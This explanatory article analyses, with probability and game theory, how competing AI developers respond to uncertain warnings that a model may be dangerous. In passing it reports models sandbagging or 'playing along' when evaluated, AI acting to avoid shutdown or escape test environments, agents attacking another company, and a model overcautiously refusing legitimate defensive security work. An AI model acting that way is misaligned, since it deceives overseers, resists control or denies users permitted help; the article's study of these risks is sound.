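# How AI developers respond to uncertain warnings of danger: deploying, holding back and withdrawing under competition

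## What a warning tells a developer, and what it can do in response

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, test them for dangerous abilities before release, and often get a result well before anyone can confirm what it means. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that an upcoming model, Astra, had done so well in preliminary tests that the company "cannot rule out" a Critical level of hacking ability, which roughly means the ability to break into many well-defended systems without human help. The warning could have been a false alarm, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September further tests had convinced the company that Astra met the Critical threshold.

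In the weeks between, a developer has to decide how seriously to take the result while its competitors keep working. This is partly a problem of probability, which the developer would face even without competitors, and partly one of strategy. Probability comes first here because it shows what a careful developer could gain by waiting.

A warning here means unconfirmed evidence that a system may be dangerous, such as a test result, an incident or a researcher's report. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a think-tank report for policymakers from the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a distinction from intelligence work. An indicator is behaviour that would in theory signal trouble, such as an AI system acting to avoid shutdown, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour occurs. The institute grades indications from level 1, where the behaviour appears only in research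 settings, to level 5, where corrective measures no longer work. This scale ranks warnings by where and how often people have seen the behaviour. It leaves out how often a harmless system would behave the same way, which matters a great deal when deciding whether to release a system. A researcher who builds a scenario to tempt a model into resisting shutdown may well get that behaviour from models that would never cause harm in ordinary use.

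### The possible responses

The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, lists most of the options. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* requires a developer that finds a model's risks unacceptable, or expects them to become unacceptable soon, to keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. The developer must also add safeguards and reassess the risk before going ahead.

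The simplest response is to deploy the system anyway. A developer can also deploy it with restrictions. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sort these into blocking particular users, limiting how much output the model produces per hour, filtering outputs or removing features, and prohibiting high-stakes uses, with full shutdown as the last resort. They were writing about models already on the market, but most of these restrictions work equally well as conditions of a first release. OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra, planning a general release but reserving the most advanced hacking-related work for a group of testers. Such restrictions require the developer to control access. O'Brien and colleagues point out that they are largely unenforceable once anyone can download the model.

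The next option to consider is usually further testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, has two tiers of tests. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model the framework covers, and sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have crossed a danger threshold. If the results leave doubt, an internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert attempts to misuse the model, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. The automated evaluations are practical to run on every model, but a deep dive takes time, during which competitors may move ahead.

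Holding means keeping a finished system back, and pausing means stopping development or training for a while. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also distinguishes pausing internal training from holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems told the Associated Press that this later version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A hold costs the developer one product's revenue for as long as it lasts, while a pause can also delay every later system. But a hold does nothing about danger inside the laboratory, and a model that can break out of its test environment can do damage before it is released. For that reason, the OpenAI framework requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, and requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards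 that would meet the standard for that level.

Last, a developer can withdraw a system from use after releasing it. Customers may have built it into their own products by then, so withdrawing it may have different drawbacks from never releasing it.

### How far a warning should move belief

Suppose that one new system in ten is dangerous, in the sense that deploying it would cause a catastrophe. A test flags 80% of dangerous systems but also 20% of safe ones. (The figures are illustrative.) Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 80 of them; 900 are safe and the test flags 180 of those. That makes 260 flags, of which 80 are correct. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does the same sum in one line:

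P(danger | flag) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

So a flag raises the probability of danger from 10% to 31% and lowers the probability of safety, written π, from 0.90 to 0.69. A flag is four times as likely if the danger is real (80%) as if it is not (20%). This likelihood ratio measures the strength of the warning, and multiplying the prior odds of danger, 1:9, by it gives the new odds, 4:9.

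Most flags in this example are false alarms, even though the test is right about four in five dangerous systems and four in five safe ones. OpenAI says in its framework that it wants evaluations with "high precision and high recall". Recall is the share of dangerous systems that a test flags, here 80%. Precision is the share of flagged systems that are dangerous, here 31%, and it depends partly on how common dangerous systems are. If only one system in a hundred were dangerous, the same test would have a precision of about 4%.

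Tests also usually measure something other than π. The Astra tests measured an ability, but whether that ability leads to catastrophe depends on who gets access, how well the safeguards work and whether the model stays within its instructions. OpenAI could therefore become surer of the capability it had been warned about and still conclude that release was acceptable, because it judged that its new safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

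### The choice without a rival

Now give the developer something to win and something to lose. If it deploys and the system is safe, it gains a prize V = 4. If the system is dangerous, it suffers a loss D = 10. Release costs I = 1 either way, and abandoning the system brings 0. The units are arbitrary, since only the proportions matter. Deploying is then worth, on average,

4π − 10(1 − π) − 1

which is above zero only when π exceeds 11/14, or about 0.786. Before any test, at π = 0.90, the developer would deploy and expect 1.6. After the flag, deploying is worth −1.31, so a developer that had to choose at once between deploying and abandoning would abandon.

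| Evidence so far | Probability of danger | π | Value of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| One flag | 31% | 0.69 | −1.31 |
| One flag, then a clean second test | 10% | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| Two flags | 64% | 0.36 | −5.96 |

The decision depends heavily on D, which counts only the developer's own losses. The OpenAI framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and most of that would fall on other people. If the developer bore only 3 of the 10, its threshold would drop to about 0.57 and it would deploy despite the flag.

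The same calculation applies to a restricted release. If restrictions halve the prize to 2 and π is still 0.69, they must also reduce the loss from 10 to 1.25 for release to break even. Giving up half the benefit is therefore worthwhile only if it removes seven-eighths of the damage. That is demanding, but may be achievable where the danger comes from a narrow set of abilities that the developer can withhold from most users.

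### What a second test is worth

The developer can hold the system back and run a second test before deciding whether to deploy it. The second test is as accurate as the first and independent of it, so whatever caused an error in the first would not affect the second.

With probability 8/13, about 62%, the second test comes back clean. A clean result is four times more probable for a safe system than for a dangerous one, so it exactly cancels the earlier flag. Danger returns to 10%, and deploying is worth 1.6 again. With probability 5/13 the second test also flags the system, danger rises to 64%, and the developer abandons it for 0. Before any cost of delay, the option to wait and test is therefore worth

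(8/13) × 1.6 + (5/13) × 0 ≈ 0.98

against −1.31 for deploying now and 0 for giving up. A developer with no rival should wait as long as waiting costs it less than 0.98. The same test would have been worth much less earlier on: run before any warning, it raises the expected result only from 1.60 to 1.94, a gain of 0.34. Evidence is most valuable when it has a good chance of changing the decision, and the first flag has put the developer in just that position.

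This calculation assumes that the two tests are independent, which they may not be. If both share a fault, such as an unrealistic environment that makes harmless models look dangerous, the second will repeat the first result and the developer will learn nothing from it. A more awkward problem is that the model may behave differently when tested. OpenAI's framework calls this sandbagging, and treats any one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge later. O'Brien and colleagues likewise warn that a deceptive system might work out that it is being evaluated and "play along".

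If the second test catches only half of dangerous systems instead of 80%, while still clearing 80% of safe ones, a clean result raises π only to 0.783, just short of the threshold. The developer would then abandon the system whatever the result, so the value of waiting falls from 0.98 to zero. The developer needs a second test that is good at catching danger, and deep dives are worthwhile to the extent that they provide one.

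### The cost of a false alarm

After the first flag, abandoning the system is the better choice on average, but it usually means giving up a system that would have done no harm. There is still a 69% chance that the system is safe, and abandoning a safe system forgoes a net gain of 3 (the prize minus the cost of release). Weighted by that chance, the forgone gain is 2.08. The expected loss avoided is 3.38, so abandoning is better by 1.31.

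People outside the company bear some of the burden of its caution, as they would bear the harm from a dangerous system. Fortune (2026) gave the example of a user who asks Astra to help find and patch a security flaw and is refused because the model mistakes the request for an attack. OpenAI acknowledged that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work, "including defensive cybersecurity", and expected them to interfere more at launch than it ultimately intended. Holding back a system that could help defenders as well as attackers leaves some flaws unrepaired.

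How sure a developer should be before acting depends on how much it would lose by acting. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule the company adopted for its internal monitoring after its AI agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. When the monitors raise an alert of the highest priority, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false positive. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on continuing, which makes sense when an interruption is short and easy to reverse. If stopping meant a loss of 0.1 in the units above, and continuing risked a loss of 10, a 1% chance of danger would be enough to justify stopping. Applying the same rule to whole product launches would lead to far greater losses, since most first flags in the example are false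 alarms.

### What a rival changes

The analysis so far assumes that the prize will still be there after the second test, but it may not be if competitors are close behind. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, another leading developer, called a six-week delay to his company's next training run "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No specific incident had prompted that delay. Suppose a rival launches while the developer is testing, and the developer's prize shrinks from 4 to 2.2. Deploying after a clean second test would then be worth roughly nothing, and so would waiting for the test.

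This alone does not make it sensible to deploy at once. Deploying immediately is still worth −1.31, so a developer that has lost the benefit of waiting would do better to abandon the system. For a warned developer to release, competition has to change something else, usually the assumption that abandoning guarantees a payoff of 0. If the rival may deploy a similarly dangerous system, the developer that held back can still suffer a shared catastrophe, meaning a loss that falls on every developer whichever one deployed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the extreme case, in which all players bear the catastrophic loss alike. The loss therefore does not affect the comparison between moving first and moving second, while a winner-takes-all prize "compresses the value of waiting".

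Game theory studies situations like these, in which the result of each choice depends on what others choose. In an equilibrium, no developer can gain by changing only its own choice, though all of them may dislike the outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by deploying whatever the other does, yet both would prefer both holding back to both deploying. In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt or assurance game, a developer does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to deploy if its rival deploys.

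A trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma can look alike from outside, since the developers may both end up deploying in either one, but they call for different remedies. In a trust dilemma, a developer that is confident its rival will hold back has reason to hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, that confidence makes deploying more tempting, so something has to change the payoffs before either developer has reason to hold back. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an economic model of firms whose research creates a common risk of disaster, finds a trust dilemma when that risk is high relative to profits, with each firm preferring to stop if and only if its rivals stop. It may be hard for a developer to be confident that its rivals will stop, because much of what they do is hidden. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this by assuming that a firm's internal capabilities become observable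 only after a lag.

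## When two developers read the same warning

Suppose two equally advanced developers have each finished a similar system and have seen the same evidence about it. They agree on the probability, π, that the systems are safe, and each has to deploy or hold without knowing what the other will do. The prize, the loss and the cost of release are 4, 10 and 1, as before. If both deploy, they split the prize. If one system is dangerous, the other is too, and each developer loses 10 in a catastrophe whether one or both deployed. This game is an illustration and does not come from the literature, though several published models have a similar structure.

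The table gives one developer's payoffs. Its rival's are the mirror image.

| | Rival holds | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds | 0 | −10(1 − π) |
| Developer deploys | 4π − 10(1 − π) − 1 | 2π − 10(1 − π) − 1 |

A developer whose rival holds is in the same position as a developer with no rival, and deploys when π exceeds 0.786.

If the rival deploys, the developer will suffer any catastrophe whether or not it deploys too. The term −10(1 − π) therefore appears in the payoffs of both options and cancels out. Deploying then brings half the prize, 2π, at a release cost of 1, so it is better whenever π exceeds 0.5. Competition can thus lead a developer to release a system that it would have abandoned without a rival.

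Whether the developers like the result is a separate matter. Both deploying gives each of them 12π − 11, which beats the 0 from both holding only when π exceeds 0.917. The game therefore has four ranges:

- Above 0.917, both deploy and both gain by it.
- From 0.786 to 0.917, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both deploy and both lose by it.
- From 0.5 to 0.786, it is a trust dilemma, with one equilibrium in which both hold and another in which both deploy.
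- Below 0.5, each holds even if the other deploys.

### How strong the warning has to be

We can restate these cutoffs as likelihood ratios, the factors by which evidence must multiply the odds of danger to reach them. Before any test, those odds are 1:9. At π = 0.786 they are 3:11, so a warning needs a likelihood ratio of about 2.45 to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. At π = 0.5 the odds are even, which requires a ratio of 9. The cutoff at 0.917 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.82. Because this is below 1, reaching that cutoff takes mildly reassuring evidence rather than a warning.

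| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | π | Deploy alone | Hold while rival deploys | Both deploy | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test | 0.25 | 0.97 | 2.62 | −0.27 | 0.68 | Both gain from deploying |
| None | 1 | 0.90 | 1.60 | −1.00 | −0.20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Weak warning | 2 | 0.82 | 0.45 | −1.82 | −1.18 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| One flag | 4 | 0.69 | −1.31 | −3.08 | −2.69 | Trust dilemma |
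| Two independent flags | 16 | 0.36 | −5.96 | −6.40 | −6.68 | Each holds regardless |

The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma even before a warning arrives, because they split one prize but each pays the full cost of release and bears the full loss. After a weak warning, such as a flag from a test that catches 40% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, both correctly raise their estimates of the danger but still deploy. Their expected outcome is then worse than it was before the warning.

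The flag from the original example, with its ratio of 4, is strong enough to make restraint possible. If both developers hold back, neither wants to deploy, because deploying alone is worth −1.31. But if each expects the other to deploy, both will. Each then gets −2.69 and can't do better by changing only its own choice. The test would have to be considerably better for a warning to make both hold back whatever each expects of the other. A test that caught 90% of dangerous systems and flagged only 10% of safe ones would just reach that cutoff.

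In a trust dilemma, holding is the better choice on average when a developer's confidence that the other will hold, q, is at least (2π − 1)/(10 − 12π). At a likelihood ratio of 2.5, just past the cutoff, a developer would have to be 93% sure that its rival will hold. It needs to be 50% sure at a ratio of 3, and only 23% sure at 4. Modestly stronger evidence can therefore make restraint much less dependent on trust in the rival, provided that both developers have read the evidence the same way, which private test results may prevent.

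### What the cutoffs depend on

The exact figures matter less than how each developer ranks the outcomes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same point about the payoff table it uses to present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a case it then disputes. But some of the illustration's assumptions affect the ranking.

The upper boundary of the trust dilemma depends partly on how much of the loss each developer counts as its own. If each bore only 3 of the 10, that boundary would fall to about 0.57, just as a lone developer's threshold did. The flag would then leave the developers in a prisoner's dilemma, and it would take a ratio of 6.75 to get them out of it. The lower cutoff of 0.5 would not move, since the loss cancels out of that comparison. Increasing the loss that developers bear can therefore give them a reason to hold if their rivals do, but in this game it cannot make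 them hold if their rivals don't.

The lower cutoff depends on the cost of release relative to half the prize. A developer that has finished its system may need to spend little more to release it. If releasing cost 0.25 instead of 1, the cutoff would drop to 0.125, and a warning would need a likelihood ratio of 63 before either developer would hold back whatever the other did. The claim that a very strong warning would make both developers hold back is therefore less secure than the claim that a weak one would not change their decisions.

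The assumption of a common danger matters even more. If each system instead had an independent chance of being dangerous, a second deployment would add a second risk. After the flag, a developer facing a rival that deploys would then get −5.25 by deploying too and −3.08 by holding, so it would hold. Before any warning, at π = 0.90, each developer would want to deploy if the other held and to hold if the other deployed, which game theorists call a game of chicken. Real systems probably fall in between. Companies that use similar methods may well build in similar faults, but they train their models separately and protect them with different safeguards. A developer that says it may as well release because a competitor already has is assuming that its own system adds little to the danger, which it could test.

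### Whose catastrophe it is

In published models, an AI race is sometimes a prisoner's dilemma and sometimes a trust dilemma, depending in large part on who the players are and how much they stand to lose.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the policy institute RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models a race between two countries, intended to resemble the United States and China. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. In the model, one of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people on most or all economic and military tasks. The country that develops it first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's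 chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c.

Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it becomes what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, another name for a trust dilemma. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25 (illustrative figures), being first is worth 8 more than being second. The expected gain from accelerating alone is only a quarter of that, so a shared cost above 2 is enough to make it a coordination game. A warning would enter the model as an increase in c.

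*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a game much like the illustration to companies as well as countries. Its version has no cost of release, and the switch to holding back comes when the probability of catastrophe exceeds the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the catastrophic loss. A 10% chance of catastrophe is enough if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad. One reader objected that a leader who hopes advanced AI will greatly extend his own life may value winning about as highly as he fears catastrophe, which would make the required probability much higher.

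Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a trust dilemma by another route. They accept, for the sake of argument, the usual premises of those who want the United States to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. These premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational actors that put their own survival first. But a technology that powerful would also give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, threaten its owner if it escaped control, and give whoever ran it enough power to overturn democratic government at home. A state that cares about survival should therefore prefer that nobody build it. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back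 alone gets 0. Holding back then has the higher expected payoff whenever a state thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine, which is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still work.

Their own discussion also shows how the argument could fail. They imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If being at China's mercy is as bad for the United States as losing control, the United States will build. This choice depends on losing the race being about as bad as catastrophe, and on the rival being fairly likely to go ahead. It does not require the government to be reckless about human survival.

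For harms short of a catastrophe that kills everyone, a model of states is likely to overstate how readily companies would hold back. A company that loses a market to a competitor loses much less than a country that loses its independence, which should make holding back easier. But two of the three dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe, war between great powers and the end of democratic checks, would mainly harm people outside the company that caused them. A government that takes its citizens' deaths into account may see a trust dilemma where a company that considers only its own losses sees a prisoner's dilemma. The company's directors may take those deaths into account too, and its owners would not escape a catastrophe that killed everyone.

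### Whether holding still helps when the rival goes ahead

In the RAND model, accelerating is always the best reply to a rival that accelerates. As in the illustration, the rival has already brought about the shared harm, and the model has no penalty for release to weigh against the better chance of winning. No warning, however alarming, would make a country keep to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* reaches almost the same conclusion, finding that the trust dilemma persists until catastrophe is certain. The writer concedes in the discussion below the post that this result assumes only the winner's system is dangerous. If the loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, there would be a range of risk in which each side would hold back regardless of what the other did.

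Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for such a range in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Pausing is fully safe, while racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −C to everyone. A state that pauses is slower but can still win, and if it does, no catastrophe follows. A state therefore has a reason to pause even if its rival races, because pausing might prevent a catastrophe.

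Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both pause if each expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it. When the two states are equal, the winner takes everything and the outcome of the contest is fairly predictable, their formulas give a boundary between Preemption and Trust at a C of about 1.6, meaning that a mutual pause becomes possible once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. The boundary between Trust and Safe Harmony, above which a state would pause alone, is at about 8.9. If the outcome is less predictable, with their uncertainty parameter at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

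Subversion arises only when one player is far ahead of the other, so it does not appear in a game between two equals, like the illustration. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, subversion appears for values of C between roughly 1.4 and 3.6. The leader is far enough ahead to be careful, while the laggard has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners. This may be the most relevant of the four worlds for a leading AI company that receives a warning, because holding back could let a less careful competitor catch up.

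The model has two problems when used to study warnings. The same number sets both how dangerous racing is and how much it speeds up development, so the danger cannot rise on its own. Raising the risk of racing from 15% to 30% moves the boundary of Safe Harmony between equals up from about 8.9 to 21, because the riskier race is also faster. A real warning would tell a developer that its system is more dangerous than it thought, but would not make the system any quicker to build. The model also assumes that only the winner's caution matters. That seems better suited to a single decisive invention than to commercial AI models, which several companies release within months of one another.

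Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because the perceived harm from uncontrolled AI is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't measure C, which is how bad governments think a catastrophe would be relative to winning. It is even weaker evidence of how companies compare the two.

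### More rivals, and what they know about each other

In a widely cited early model from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), players choose how careful to be rather than whether to go ahead. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it avoids disaster with probability s. A team gets 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's success, where e is called "enmity". When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

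If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that cuts safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the cut adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as enmity (e) or the number of teams (n) rises, and it increases with µ because teams gain less from cutting safety when ability matters more.

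Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, so that capability varies by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all precautions, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No knowledge of capability | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
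| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams makes disaster more likely throughout this table, although it can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Surprisingly, teams that know their positions are in more danger than teams that don't, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead.

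This result doesn't show that developers should keep warnings to themselves, because the information in the model is about who is ahead. The teams already know exactly how their precautions affect the risk, so a warning would add nothing to what they know. One team also always builds the AI, so the model has no outcome in which everyone holds back. Armstrong and colleagues don't specify who the teams are, but Bova, Müller and Harack later restated the model with firms as the players in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

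In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the eventual AGI is more dangerous. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they still race, even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good.

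In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explained why a firm would do that: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that stayed out would suffer the catastrophe all the same, so it may as well try to win. This is the cancelled loss from the illustration, where both developers deploy after the flag and expect −2.69 each. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they make it more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, giving firms more to spend can improve safety when there are few of them. Restricting computing power might therefore reduce safety in a market with two or three developers.

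The illustration differs on the effect of adding developers. With three developers and a prize split equally, the third gains from joining two rivals only if π exceeds 0.75. After the flag it would hold, leaving two to deploy, because each entrant pays a fixed cost for a shrinking share. The teams in *Racing to the precipice* pay nothing to enter. But the third developer's restraint does little to reduce the risk, since the danger is common to all the systems and one deployment is enough to cause the catastrophe. Restraint succeeds only if every developer holds. If a developer is 80% sure that each of two rivals will hold, and their choices are independent, it can be only 64% sure that both will.

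### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Laboratory experiments can show whether people behave as such games predict. The closest evidence comes from climate change research, in experiments where a group must restrain itself to avoid a disaster that would hit every member.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) argues that a known threshold for catastrophe can turn climate negotiations, usually seen as a prisoner's dilemma, into a coordination game. In the laboratory, a known threshold made cooperation almost certain. Players still cooperated when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold lay. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) gives the theory, and adds that even a known threshold typically fails to produce enough cooperation if the benefit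 of avoiding the catastrophe is too small relative to the cost of avoiding it.

Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up experiment, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the amount of uncertainty. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the design. Players in groups of ten could each contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each player €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Players could first propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each version of the threshold.

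| Threshold (chips) | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 150, known | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0% |

The sudden drop can be explained by comparing what a chip is worth to the player who contributes it with what it costs. If the threshold may be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the contributor, plus the €0.05 return, and an expensive chip costs €1. The chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. With a range of 140 to 160, the chip is worth €0.80 to its contributor, which is still less than it costs. With a range of 145 to 155, it is worth €1.55. Contributing pays when the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Even then, more than half the groups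 failed, as one might expect in a game where contributing makes sense only if enough others do it.

Hurlstone and colleagues then tested the effect of a warning that arrived partway through the game. They gave 240 people, in groups of six, $40 each and ten rounds to contribute to a common fund. If a group's fund fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of the money they had left. At first, most groups knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, "albeit not reliably so".

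This fits the cutoffs in the illustration fairly well. People given a vague warning carried on as before, while a precise warning made restraint possible without guaranteeing it. But the players faced a different kind of uncertainty from a developer with a flagged system. They knew that contributing too little would lead to catastrophe, and were unsure how much was enough. The developer doesn't know whether there is any danger at all, which is arguably closer to the uncertainty about impact that did not stop people cooperating in 2012. The threshold experiments apply more directly to a slower problem, in which each company makes its models a little more capable and nobody knows how much capability is too much. Each step adds only slightly to the danger, and the company that takes it gets the whole commercial benefit.

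In other respects, cooperation was easier in the laboratory than it is in the AI industry. A group of ten could still reach 150 chips if two members contributed nothing, while a single developer that deploys a dangerous system exposes everyone. Players who held back their chips kept some money, but they did not take customers from the others. On the other hand, the players were risking a few euros or dollars in front of strangers, while the managers of an AI company would be thinking about a disaster that could ruin them. The experiments are better evidence that behaviour can change abruptly with the quality of a warning than of how precise a warning would have to be for a company to act on it.

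## When each developer reads the danger differently

The two developers considered so far had the same evidence and agreed on what it meant. Real companies each test their own systems and don't publish all the results, so they can disagree about how likely the same danger is, and even small disagreements can change who deploys.

### When one optimist is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of agents who are not competing and can each do something that would affect everyone. All of them want only what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate the value of acting, and the estimates contain random errors. If each agent acts whenever its own estimate is positive, the most optimistic one in effect decides for the whole group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after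 the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

Suppose that releasing a system is really worth −1 to the world, and that each developer's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A developer will release the system by mistake only if its error is above +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N developers makes this mistake is

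1 − 0.84^N

or 29% for two developers, 50% for four and 58% for five. The test from the earlier example leads to a similar result. It misses one dangerous system in five, so if five developers have similar dangerous systems and test them independently, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them gets a clean result.

Bostrom and colleagues argue that agents in this position should be less willing to act alone, and they suggest several ways to go about it. The agents can pool their evidence, take a vote or leave the decision to one of their number. (Their deliberately arbitrary example is the tallest.) With five developers, their model implies the following:

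| Who decides | Chance of releasing a system worth −1 | Chance of releasing a system worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer for itself | 58% | Almost 100% |
| One developer chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Average of all five estimates | 1% | 99% |

Developers that can't communicate can still correct for the curse by requiring a higher estimate before they act. If all the others are holding, a developer that wants to release is the most optimistic of the group, and it should take that into account when estimating the system's value. When the true values of such systems vary around zero as much as the errors do, Bostrom and colleagues put the best threshold at 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. With four developers, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance of releasing the bad system from 50% to 9%, while a system worth +1 still has a 94% chance of release.

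The same reasoning applies to test results. A clean test lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 3%. But if two rivals with similar systems are holding back because their tests indicated danger, the three results together put the probability of danger at 31%, and the developer with the clean test should hold back too. It would have to know why they were holding back, though, since they might just not have finished.

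Scientists have deferred to one another in roughly this way before. Bostrom and colleagues describe how a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines.

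Competing AI companies seem less likely to do the same. The principle applies to agents who act for the common good, and a company that defers to its rivals may also give up a competitive advantage. The model also assumes that an action is worth the same whoever takes it, but a company may believe that its safeguards make its release safer than a rival's, and it may sometimes be right.

Another weakness of voting is that a participant may ignore the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a project to cool the climate. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, but the fifth intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that the four might be justified in excluding it from the vote. This would give nations a reason to comply, but it would not stop one that had already decided to go ahead.

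How bad the curse is also depends on whether the developers' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed test and so always made the same errors, they would wrongly release 16% of the time, the same rate as a single developer. The curse would disappear, but a vote would no longer help.

Another objection, made in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that unilateral action has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved of what they did, and their examples include Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They reply that the curse may have done good by offsetting a strong pressure to conform. That defence of unilateral action seems weak for AI releases, where commercial pressure already pushes companies to act.

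If any single developer could block a release, beneficial systems would often be held back instead. With five developers and the same errors, at least one would object to a system worth +1 in 58% of cases.

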